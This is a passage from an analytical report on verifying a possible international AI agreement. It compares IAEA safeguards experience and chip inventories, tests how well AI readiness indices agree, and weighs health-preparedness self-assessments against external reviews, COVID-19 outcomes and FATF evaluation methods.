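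The brief also credits the pilot phase with new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven states. At least one pilot state, Saudi Arabia, has since made an important legal change. Between July 2024 and June 2025, it gave up an old version of a protocol for states with little nuclear material. The protocol had suspended the country's duty to send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out verification there. Outsiders can confirm this change without relying on anyone's opinion of COMPASS, but they cannot tell whether the program contributed to it, because Saudi Arabia's growing nuclear plans gave it other reasons to make the change.

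The IAEA probably has the data for a better test. It receives states' reports and knows which arrived late, how many contained errors and how often inspectors had to ask for corrections. It could compare a state's figures from before and after a mission, and compare them with figures from similar states that had no mission. The comparison would still be biased, because a government that volunteers for a review may already be planning to improve. The IAEA tracks each state's COMPASS work plan every quarter, but when it published the brief, it was still only planning to evaluate whether the improvements last.

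Outsiders cannot easily do the test because the IAEA's annual safeguards report goes to its Board of Governors, which authorizes the release of only some parts. In June 2026, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna supported a partial release and said that delays and omissions in states' reporting were continuing problems. A count of those delays by country would be better evidence about national systems than quotes from satisfied officials, but states might resist publishing it.

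Funding limits how far COMPASS can act on its findings. The program relies mainly on voluntary contributions, which have come from nine countries so far in the current cycle. If an AI agreement reviewed its members but had no budget to help them, the problems it identified would go unfixed.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the material Iraq had declared, and it matched the accounts. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers under a UN Security Council resolution uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspections did not cover.

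Iraq's accounts were largely correct but far from complete. Checking the items on a list can show that each entry is accurate, but it can't reveal a building that was left off. The officials who kept Iraq's declared material in order helped the country look like a reliable member of the treaty. If ISSAS had existed then, a mission could have reviewed Iraq's records without error and still given the country a favorable report.

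Even the declared material was less secure than the accounts suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors can't tell from an accurate inventory of material at the last inspection what the government will do with it later.

The IAEA responded by developing the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, 144 had an additional protocol in force in June 2025. The agency also compares declarations with evidence that does not depend on the SSAC's honesty, including satellite images, trade data and environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work.

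Declarations can still turn out to be incomplete. In July 2026, Syria declared nuclear material at a previously undeclared location that it had only recently identified, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The new declaration was a sign of cooperation. A government may sincerely promise a full declaration without knowing everything an earlier government hid. An AI agreement would need a way for such a state to correct its register without facing the same penalty as a state caught hiding chips.

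### Which IAEA tools could work for AI

Krawec (2026) assessed 24 IAEA tools, looked for an equivalent of each for AI models and computing power, and discussed three in detail. The paper, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, was presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Krawec judged how technically complex each tool would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. These judgments are based on how the tools work, and nobody has tried out the AI versions.

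A database of public information is the most feasible of the three. The IAEA's version searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear work, and updates twice a day. Software labels each item by country and predicts its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard the item. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company.

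Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as details of trade in uranium ore. AI companies already publish some information about their models and could add summaries of computing use or safety test results, though they would be free to leave out anything embarrassing.

Krawec gives the lowest rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemized account of all nuclear material at a facility. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of a data center's chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates it low because it requires a central body with the power to demand such lists, and none exists.

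These ratings measure how easily people could introduce each tool today, so they need a different reading once there is an agreement. A treaty could create the missing body, and some designers of AI verification think a basic chip register could be ready within a year. The inventory would then be the most useful of the three for checking a declaration. The public database would still help find omissions, such as a data center that a company has announced but that is missing from the national register.

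Krawec's inventory proposal would also have companies report directly to the international body, whereas the IAEA normally relies on national authorities to pass on reports from nuclear operators. Direct reporting would give a weak government less work and make it harder for that government to alter the figures. However, the international body would still need the state to compel companies that refused to report and to search for owners that had never come forward.

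Chips are easier than nuclear material to count. At a plant that handles uranium powder or liquid, measurements are never exact, so accountants calculate the material unaccounted for:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 507 kg, it has 3 kg unaccounted for. If its measurements could be off by 4 kg in total, it may have lost nothing. If a data center starts with 5,000 chips, receives 800, ships 300 and ends with 5,460, it should have 5,500, so 40 are missing, and measurement uncertainty cannot explain them. Someone may have miscounted or recorded a shipment wrongly, but inspectors can find out by checking serial numbers.

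A correct count of chips reveals less than a correct count of nuclear material. To make a bomb from declared material, a state usually has to remove or process it in a way that inspectors have a good chance of detecting. A data center can switch from permitted work to a banned training run without moving any chips, and its customer may be in another country. Chips also leave no equivalent of the uranium particles that inspectors can collect with cotton swabs.

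The threshold amount is also less stable for AI hardware than for nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and new engineering methods do not regularly lower that figure. The amount of hardware needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling as chips and training methods improve. An AI agreement would therefore have to revise its limits and self-assessment questions regularly, and after a revision, a state that had met last year's requirements might have hundreds more sites to register.

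The biggest practical difference between nuclear material and AI chips may be whether the national authority already knows who owns them. A nuclear operator normally needs a license before it can obtain material, so the authority knows whom to ask for records. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Uppsala University. Companies and universities in most countries can buy AI chips without telling any regulator, and many already have. An authority for AI would have to find these owners before it could check their accounts.

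## Whether AI readiness indices agree with one another

If several indices measure the same capacity, a country that scores well on one should score well on the others. Members of an AI agreement could check this using only published scores. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 1 means that the two sets of scores form a straight upward line when plotted against each other, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If r is negative, countries that score high on one index tend to score low on the other.

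Suppose three indices each score the same four countries.

| Country | Index A | Index B | Index C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| X | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Y | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Each index averages 50, so a country's difference from the average is its score minus 50. For A and C, multiplying each country's two differences and adding the products gives (30 × 10) + (10 × −10) + (−10 × 20) + (−30 × −20) = 600. The squared differences add up to 2,000 for A and 1,000 for C, so r = 600 ÷ √(2,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.42. The same steps give about 0.96 for A and B.

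Correlation does not depend on how high the scores are. An index that gave every country half its score on A would have a correlation of 1 with A. But if an agreement required 50 points for entry, W and X would qualify under A, while no country would qualify under the other index.

### Seven indices compared

In *Are We Ready for AI?* (November 2025), Eduardo Levy Yeyati of Universidad Torcuato di Tella calculated these correlations for seven indices. The first five in the table include one from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The last three columns show where China, India and Estonia rank.

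| Index | What it mainly measures | Countries | China | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, Government AI Readiness Index | Governments' ability to use AI in public services | 183 | 23 | 45 | 21 |
| IMF, AI Preparedness Index | How prepared economies and workers are for AI | 174 | 29 | 65 | 5 |
| Tortoise Media, Global AI Index | AI companies, talent and investment | 83 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
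| Stanford University, Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Research and notable AI models | 36 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| OECD, Going Digital Toolkit | Use of digital technology across society | 44 | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| AGILE Index | AI development and governance | 40 | 1 | 34 | – |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, first edition | Human rights protections in AI policy | 138 | 32 | 25 | 6 |

The first five indices have an average correlation of 0.47, and all seven average 0.33. A revised *Are We Ready for AI?*, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026, gives the same figures. Adding the last two indices raises the number of pairs from 10 to 21, so the 11 new pairs average only about 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, two indices with a correlation of 0.47 agree on which of two countries is ahead about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

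Few pairs of indices have correlations close to the averages. The correlation is 0.93 between Oxford Insights and the IMF and 0.88 between Tortoise and Stanford, but 0.32 between the IMF and Stanford, 0.05 between Tortoise and the OECD, and −0.44 between Stanford and the Global Index on Responsible AI. Indices of institutions seem to agree with each other, as do indices of research and industry, but the two groups seem to agree much less with one another.

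China's best and worst ranks are 31 places apart. It ranks first on AGILE, which Chinese institutions developed, and 32nd on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which a South African think tank produces. AGILE also gives credit for AI development, where China is strong, so China's top rank there need not reflect favoritism. The gap between best and worst ranks is 30 places for Estonia and 61 for India, which ranks 4th on Stanford's index and 65th on the IMF's.

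These rank gaps can mislead because the indices cover different numbers of countries. India's 65th place out of 174 is a fairly good result. Its worst result relative to the number of countries is 34th out of 40 on AGILE. Estonia ranks 32nd on both Tortoise and Stanford, which puts it in the upper half of Tortoise's list but near the bottom of Stanford's.

### Why low agreement need not mean error

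Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides AI indices into indices of development, adoption and preparedness and indices of governance, ethics and democratic values. A country can have excellent AI laboratories and weak protections for its citizens, so Stanford's index and the Global Index on Responsible AI could both be right even if they rate it differently. The OECD toolkit is not specifically about AI, and the OECD (2026) has since published a separate AI index, so the 0.05 figure is weak evidence of how well measures of AI agree.

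The choice of countries also affects the correlation. Levy Yeyati could compare two indices only on the countries that both cover, at most 36 for any pair that includes Stanford. Smaller lists tend to leave out the weakest countries, which can lower a correlation sharply. In the example above, removing Z changes the correlation between A and C from 0.42 to −0.33. Small samples also make the estimate less precise. With 40 countries in common, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.27 to 0.36.

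The indices agree more closely when their scores on the same subject are compared. The infrastructure scores of Oxford Insights and the IMF correlate at 0.92, and their governance scores correlate at 0.85. The average correlation among all eight infrastructure-related scores that Levy Yeyati lists is about 0.64, nearly twice the average among the seven whole indices.

For innovation and research, the average is 0.58, but individual pairs range from 0.02 to 0.86. The lowest figure is for Stanford's research score and the IMF's score for "innovation and economic integration". The IMF's score includes import tariffs and bank lending to companies, so it unsurprisingly differs from a count of research papers. A treaty secretariat would need to compare the underlying indicators, because scores with similar names can measure very different things.

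AGILE's governance scores are harder to explain, since none has a correlation above 0.33 with the governance scores of Oxford Insights or the IMF. Even within AGILE, the scores for governance instruments and governance effectiveness have a correlation of only 0.29. The sample is small, but if the scores measure what their names suggest, having rules is a poor guide to whether those rules work.

All of the Oxford data predate the 2025 redesign, so the 0.93 correlation with the IMF's index does not apply to the current Oxford index. Levy Yeyati dates the data to 2023, though China's 23rd place matches the 2024 edition.

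### Shared data and national wealth

Two indices can also agree because they use the same sources. According to UCLA, the older Oxford index drew on the World Bank's governance indicators, the UN's survey of digital government and the World Economic Forum's survey of executives. The documentation for the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* lists data from all three organizations. The Oxford index also used the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI. A secretariat that consulted several of these indices would count some of the evidence twice.

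Suppose two indices each give a weight of w to the same survey and the rest to data that have nothing in common. If all the data vary equally, then:

r = w² ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²)

The correlation is 0.5 when the shared survey has half the weight and 0.9 when it has three quarters. The second figure is close to the correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices. Those two indices may have much less data in common, but the example shows that shared data alone can produce a correlation of 0.9, without any independent confirmation.

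National wealth is another influence that the Oxford and IMF indices share. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, doubling a country's GDP per person goes with about five more points on each index. Income and a marker for Latin America together explain 39% of the variation in Oxford scores and 43% in IMF scores. Alone, these two factors could produce a correlation between the indices of at most √(0.39 × 0.43), or about 0.41. The rest of the 0.93 correlation must have other sources, such as shared data or a real capacity that both indices measure.

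Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, tested 67 historical, political and economic variables as predictors of the IMF's 2023 scores. Life expectancy, higher education and economic size in 1960, before any country had an AI policy, were among the most reliable predictors, and countries with more coups and revolutions scored lower. The IMF index probably measures something real and lasting about these countries, but much of it is general development, which members could look up without an AI index.

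The IMF advises against using its index for rankings because several indicators record people's perceptions. It classifies 10 of the 29 listed indicators this way, including all those on regulation and ethics. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, points out that such data cannot distinguish a well-run strategy from a badly run one. If Oxford Insights uses the same survey of executives, the agreement between its index and the IMF's does not correct this weakness.

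### Commitments and implementation

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026, separates what governments have promised from what they have done. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Center hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to gather evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The experts recorded laws, policies and other frameworks, then looked for signs that officials were carrying them out, such as budgets, oversight bodies or monitoring systems. The index also covers civil society's involvement and the conditions that support good policy. According to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), over 1,000 people answered the open call for researchers, and the Center planned to release all the evidence as open data.

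The average country scores about 35 out of 100. The experts found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks, and for 45% of those in the Global South (broadly, developing countries). A treaty body that knew only that a state had such a framework would therefore have only slightly better than even odds of finding evidence that it had been implemented.

Even this measure of implementation is fairly easy to meet, because a consultation or a training program counts. Several of the duties in an AI agreement would need proof that officials can make a company obey. Some of the missing evidence may also exist but not be public, so 45% may not be the true rate in the Global South.

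Frameworks are spreading quickly in the Global South. Since the first edition, the average number of topics a country covers has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 there, and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. But 78% of the frameworks in the South are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North, so an index that only counted documents would overstate how fast the South is catching up.

Governments do especially badly on their own use of AI. Transparency is the strongest subject in the index. 58% of countries have some kind of transparency framework, but only 18% require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses. The experts found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* finds that most countries commit to transparency about algorithms, but few have formal standards or open registers.

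A disclosure rule may not be enough either. Australia requires its agencies to report on their use of AI, but *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research showing that many fail to do so properly. Declarations under an AI agreement would have to include the government's own chips, and could run into the same problem. If ministries don't keep track of the AI systems they use, the national authority may have to search government buildings as well as private ones.

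The total score still gives credit for promises. Nigeria ranks 38th, the highest in Africa, with 45.93 points. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) reports praise for one activity, a training program for young people, and for two documents, Nigeria's data protection law and its strategy, which includes a commitment to AI literacy.

### Latin America and Africa

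Levy Yeyati argues that the main indices undervalue Latin America and other developing regions. The indices give credit for patents, formal research spending and published strategies, and can miss work that officials document only in Spanish or Portuguese. Uruguay has excellent online public services, and Kenya built a large mobile payment system without relying on a big research budget. Governments in these regions may be more capable than their scores suggest.

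The statistical evidence for this is suggestive but weak. After allowing for income, Latin American and Caribbean countries score about 9 points lower than others on the Oxford index, 6 lower on the IMF's and 13 lower on the first Global Index on Responsible AI. These gaps could reflect bias or weaker institutions. The paper's comparison of regional averages also lists 364 countries for the Oxford index, about twice the number the index covers. The regressions include a Latin American effect for Stanford's index, though Levy Yeyati writes that it covers no country in the region.

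Latin America averages 58 on AGILE, against 77 elsewhere. This is the widest of the six gaps that *Are We Ready for AI?* reports, although the paper presents AGILE as more favorable to the region. Levy Yeyati accepts that the region is falling behind, even allowing for bias in the measures.

*Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mature on Its Own* finds that four global indices together explain 95% of the variation in 17 countries' scores on the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index. Four unrelated variables would explain about 25% by chance in a sample this small, so 95% is still a strong result. It suggests that global indices rank Latin American countries in roughly the same order as a regional index does. It can't show whether global indices rate the whole region too low, because the sample includes no countries from elsewhere.

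The second Global Index on Responsible AI used local experts, which should reduce the language problem. Brazil ranks 11th and Chile 14th, both above the United States, Canada and Japan. Africa still comes last, with an average score of about 22, and only 21% of the frameworks found there are legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that the index attributes the differences to administrative, technical and financial capacity, not to a lack of political ambition. If this is right, the low scores help show where an AI agreement would need to provide help.

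Other indices also put these regions last. *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026), by the international technology industry association WITSA, gives average scores of 32.0 for Latin America and 25.0 for Africa, compared with 58.5 for Europe. But this agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. Erkkilä, of the University of Helsinki, argues that AI rankings carry over ideas from older measures of economic competitiveness.

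Scoring countries on a common set of indicators can also reveal strengths in poorer countries. Mandon compared each country's IMF score with the score predicted from the complexity of its exports and research. Ghana, Rwanda and India scored higher than predicted and higher than is typical for their income group. This method works only if every country is scored on the same indicators. It could help a treaty secretariat find governments that have achieved a lot with little money and could advise others.

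Levy Yeyati proposes keeping a common index as a baseline and adding a flexible one, which the 2026 version calls a scorecard. In the original design, each country would choose the modules that suit its strategy and set the weights after consulting businesses and civil society. Levy Yeyati intended the flexible index for national planning and specifically not as a condition for funding or international cooperation. If it were used as an entry test for an AI agreement, a state with poor export controls could choose a different module.

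## Preparedness scores compared with outside reviews and real events

Two readiness indices can agree closely and still predict a state's performance poorly. Members of an AI agreement would want a score with predictive validity, meaning that it accurately forecasts the performance it stands for. Nobody can measure this for AI duties yet, because no state has had to carry them out under a verified agreement. But in public health and financial regulation, people have compared governments' scores with outside reviews, a real emergency, and the results of their laws.

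### Self-assessments and outside reviews

The International Health Regulations are a legally binding agreement that requires 196 states to be able to detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks. Each state reports its capacities to the World Health Organization (WHO) every year. Since 2018, states have used a questionnaire called SPAR (State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting), which replaced one from 2010. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how Sierra Leone fills it in. Officials from several sectors meet for two or three days, with help from the WHO and other partners, to discuss the evidence and agree on each score.

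In 2016, the WHO introduced an outside check, the Joint External Evaluation. A state volunteers for it and first assesses itself. Then 8 to 12 foreign experts visit for about a week, make field trips, and go through 19 subjects with national officials (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017, *Joint External Evaluation*). The experts and officials work out the scores together, and the final report is public.

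The WHO had good reason to want a check on countries' own reports. In 2015, its regional offices sent missions to find out whether countries could handle an imported case of Ebola. In the Eastern Mediterranean region, 84% of the countries assessed had reported having contingency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but the missions found such plans in only 30%. All of the countries had reported having a committee to coordinate their ministries, but the missions found one in only 25%. Bell and colleagues note that the missions used a checklist specific to Ebola, which may explain part of the difference. Still, whether a committee exists should have been one of the easiest questions to answer correctly.

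*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares 108 outside reviews of 93 states with self-assessments from the same calendar year, between 2016 and 2023. Reviewers rate each item from level 1 to level 5, and the researchers multiplied the levels by 20 to get scores out of 100. On the items that both assessments cover, states rated themselves 13.2 points higher than reviewers rated them, or about two thirds of a level.

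The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 8 in 2018–20 and 6 in 2022–23. During those years, the WHO revised both tools so that more of their items matched and the steps between levels were clearer. The original questionnaire did not use five levels, so part of the early gap probably came from the scale rather than from countries overstating their readiness. By the last period, 25 of 28 shared items no longer differed significantly, but with only 22 reviews, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate gap on a single item.

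One of the three items that still differed was the work of the national focal point, the office that deals with the WHO on the state's behalf. This office is the closest equivalent in the health regulations to the national authority that an AI agreement would need. States may have trouble judging its work because its own staff often coordinate the self-assessment.

Dishonesty is only one possible cause of the gap. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who are all WHO staff, suggest that officials may give themselves credit for having a capacity, while external reviewers check whether it works. The tools also differ in wording. Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, matched 23 of the 24 SPAR items to the external tool, but the external tool required more detail for 10 of those, so a state could honestly score higher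 on SPAR.

Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, expected self-assessments to be closer to outside reviews in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and citizens can challenge an inflated score. They compared 74 outside reviews with self-assessments from 2016 and 2017 and found that reviewers' scores were 1 to 1.5 levels lower. Large gaps were more common in highly developed countries, and civil liberties made no significant difference once they accounted for development. However, Bishowkarma and colleagues found the same 11-point gap in high-income and low-income countries, so the link with development may not hold for the newer tools. Neither study gives members of an AI agreement a reason to accept a rich democracy's self-assessment without checking it.

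The studies provide little evidence on how the time between the two assessments affects the gap between their scores. Bishowkarma and colleagues used only pairs of assessments from the same year. This keeps slow changes in real capacity from distorting the gap, but it also means they couldn't measure the effect of a longer delay. That effect matters because the WHO recommends an outside review only every four or five years, and Razavi and colleagues propose using self-assessments to track progress in between.

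Self-scores can change a lot in one year. In Tsai and Turbat's data, the average self-score for legislation fell from 81.5 in 2016 to 73.5 in 2017. More countries reported in the second year, but the fall was also significant in paired tests that compared each country with itself. Laws rarely get that much worse in a year, so governments were presumably judging themselves more strictly, perhaps because they expected outside reviewers. A secretariat that compared this year's self-assessment with a review from three years ago could not easily tell whether the state's readiness had changed or the state had scored itself more or less strictly.

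Some of the recent agreement between self-assessments and outside reviews may also come from governments copying their reviewers' scores. Sierra Leone, for example, does its self-assessment at the end of the year. If reviewers visit a country in spring, officials who assess themselves in December already know what the reviewers thought.

Self-assessments are better at ordering states than at placing them on a scale. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* found correlations between 0.51 and 0.79 for matched items, with the reviewers more conservative overall. An AI agreement could therefore use self-scores to decide which states to visit first, but an entry threshold would admit too many. Subtracting 13 points from everyone would not fix this, because the average gap ranged from 8 points in Europe to 23 in South-East Asia. (That contrast is partly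 a matter of timing, since most of the South-East Asian reviews used the earliest tools.)

Self-assessments and outside reviews agreed most when scores were below 40 or above 80. Scores near the ends of a scale have less room to differ, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Still, it is reasonable to believe a government that admits it has almost no capacity. Outside reviews would be most useful for states that rate themselves at level 3 or 4.

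All of this evidence comes from states that agreed to a review, and only two of the 108 reviews took place in the Americas. States that never invite reviewers may overrate themselves more or less than these states do.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

COVID-19 gave researchers something closer to a test of preparedness scores than an outside review, which is still an opinion. The Global Health Security Index came out in late 2019, a few weeks before the first reported cases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a US nonprofit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced it by scoring 195 countries from 0 to 100, using public information to answer 140 questions about each one. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was 40.2.

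*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the external evaluations, so countries that looked better prepared tended to report more deaths. After adjusting for the share of people aged 65 and over, neither score was a significant predictor. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which shows that measures can agree closely without predicting outcomes.

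Haider and colleagues also examined how quickly 26 countries detected their first case. The risk of importing the virus by air from China explained 63% of the variation in detection time when Nepal, an outlier, was excluded, and 33% when it was included. The index explained very little additional variation. This was a weak test of alertness, though, because a country cannot detect a case before one arrives, and nobody knows exactly when the first infected traveler reached each country.

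Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 OECD members on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, which tied for 35th place on the index, performed best. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between the performance ranking and the index ranking was −0.41, meaning that countries with higher index scores tended to do worse.

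The recovery figures in that study are unreliable. New Zealand's recovery rate appears as 124%, which is impossible, and the United Kingdom's as 0.45%, which almost certainly reflects missing records. The recovery rate made up a quarter of each country's result. The study also ranked countries in mid-May 2020, which favored those where the virus had arrived late.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to remove such distortions for 177 countries. Their study in *The Lancet* covered January 2020 to September 2021 and used estimates of all infections and deaths, including those that governments had missed. It separated two things that together determine a country's death rate:

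Deaths per person = infections per person × deaths per infection

The researchers first adjusted for conditions that a government could not quickly change. For infections, these included altitude, season and income. For deaths per infection, they included age, body weight and smoking. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation in deaths per infection. The researchers then tested 28 other factors, including the index, the external evaluations and their components. None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful link with infections or deaths per infection.

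Countries where more people said they trusted their government, or trusted other people, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level might have cut infections worldwide by about 13% for trust in government and 40% for trust in other people. But causation is far from certain, because trust goes together with low corruption and low inequality, which could explain part of the link. Some of the trust surveys also date from as late as 2021, when a government's handling of the pandemic could already have affected the answers. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

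### Why the method changes the answer

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, got the opposite result from the early studies. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what a country would normally have, so a government that tested few people could not look good merely by missing cases. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at US rates:

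Mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate at age i × number of people aged i)

Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards. Countries with higher scores therefore tended to have fewer excess deaths than the ages of their populations would predict.

Suppose, for example, that Northland and Southland, the two invented states, each have a million people, but Northland's population is much older. In the reference country, COVID-19 kills 10 in every 1,000 people aged 65 or over and 0.5 in every 1,000 younger people.

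| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Deaths expected at reference rates | 3,350 | 975 |
| Deaths reported | 2,680 | 390 |
| Deaths according to a first model | 2,680 | 1,950 |
| Mortality ratio, first model | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Deaths according to a second model | 2,680 | 780 |
| Mortality ratio, second model | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Northland looks almost seven times worse than Southland on reported deaths. Estimates from the first model include many unreported deaths in Southland, and after the age adjustment Northland looks much better. Estimates from the second model include fewer unreported deaths there, and the two countries tie. If Northland has the higher preparedness score, the same pandemic could show that the score is misleading, informative or irrelevant, depending on which death figures are used.

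Real estimates differ by about as much as these two models. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center whose estimates for countries scoring below 40 are generally two to three times higher than the WHO's. When they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link with the overall index disappeared. They argue that those two sources depend more on reported deaths, which badly undercount the toll in poor countries. That is plausible, since a study in Zambia found ten times as many deaths as the official count. But almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa lacks good death records, so all three sources rely on statistical models for the countries that matter most to the result.

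The overall score also doesn't show which measures produced the link with deaths. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures and set a strict cutoff for significance, because some would look important by chance. After adjustment for income, the overall index narrowly missed the cutoff. Seven measures met it, and six of those came from the category for a country's general political and social conditions, such as government effectiveness and inequality. That category was also the only one still linked to deaths under the other two sets of death estimates. A country's record of exercising its response plans had no significant link with deaths, even before the adjustment for income. The index may have mainly measured how well a country is governed.

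The most favorable study came from people close to the index. Several of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's makers, and they thank the index team for its help. These ties don't make the result wrong, and the researchers reported the comparisons that went against them, but the ties are still a reason for some caution.

Bollyky and colleagues used estimates from the same institute as Ledesma and colleagues, so the source of the data cannot explain why they found no link. Part of the reason may be that Bollyky and colleagues analyzed infections and deaths per infection separately. If good preparation cut each by 10%, total deaths would fall by 19%, which is easier to detect than either change alone. They also adjusted for body weight, smoking and air pollution. A good health system might have improved these, so the adjustment could remove some of the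 benefit of being prepared.

The index's correlation with mortality also depends on when it is measured. For major EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation with death rates of +0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. The virus reached some well-connected, high-scoring countries first, and vaccines arrived later. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers the years up to 2024, found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but that the relationship was weak from 2022 onwards. Among advanced economies alone, or emerging economies alone, it was not significant in most years, which suggests that much of the index's success comes from separating rich countries from poorer ones.

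*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) also attributes most of the early paradox to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that preparation made things worse. It is still uncertain whether the index predicted anything that wealth and good government did not.

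### Counting cases, the closest parallel to a declaration

Deaths are only a distant measure of how well a data-gathering office does its job. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) examined how completely each government counted infections and deaths, which is closer to a declaration duty. They divided the reported numbers by estimates of the true numbers. By the end of 2021, governments had counted about 5% of infections and 39% of deaths worldwide. The share of deaths counted was 75% in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa.

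After adjustment for income, a 10% higher index score was associated with counting a 15% larger share of infections and an 11% larger share of deaths. These are relative increases, so a country that would otherwise count 40% of its deaths would count about 44%. The index looks more useful for predicting how completely a country counts infections and deaths than for predicting how many people die. This also helps to explain the early studies, in which high-scoring countries reported more deaths partly because they found more of them.

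The detailed results give less support for picking relevant indicators from an index. The item for real-time surveillance and reporting, which sounds like the best guide to complete counting, had no link with the share of infections counted. Neither did the category for compliance with international norms. General social and political conditions again had the strongest link of the six categories. In an AI readiness index, an item called "reporting capacity" could likewise predict accurate reports less well than a general measure of government.

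The test is also less independent than it appears, because its figure for true infections is an estimate from the same institute as before. If the institute's model overestimates infections in poorly governed countries, those countries will seem to record a smaller share of their infections than they really do. Inspectors under an AI agreement would depend much less on modeled estimates, because they could count chips directly.

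### Laws and results in the fight against money laundering

Financial regulators deal with people who hide things on purpose, so their experience is useful for an agreement that would require companies to report chips. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from member countries assess one another's countries, and the state being assessed has to prove that it meets the standards. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, each evaluation covers technical compliance and effectiveness, and effectiveness is the main component.

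Technical compliance means that a country has the laws, regulations and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations require. As FinIntegrity explains, assessors rate the country on each recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, depending on whether it has no shortcomings or has minor, moderate or major ones. A law that lets police freeze a suspect's bank account would count even if police had never used it.

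Effectiveness ratings measure whether the system works. Assessors rate the country's effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators pursue money laundering cases and courts convict offenders. For the same freezing law, they would ask how often the police had used it, against whom, and how much money they had recovered.

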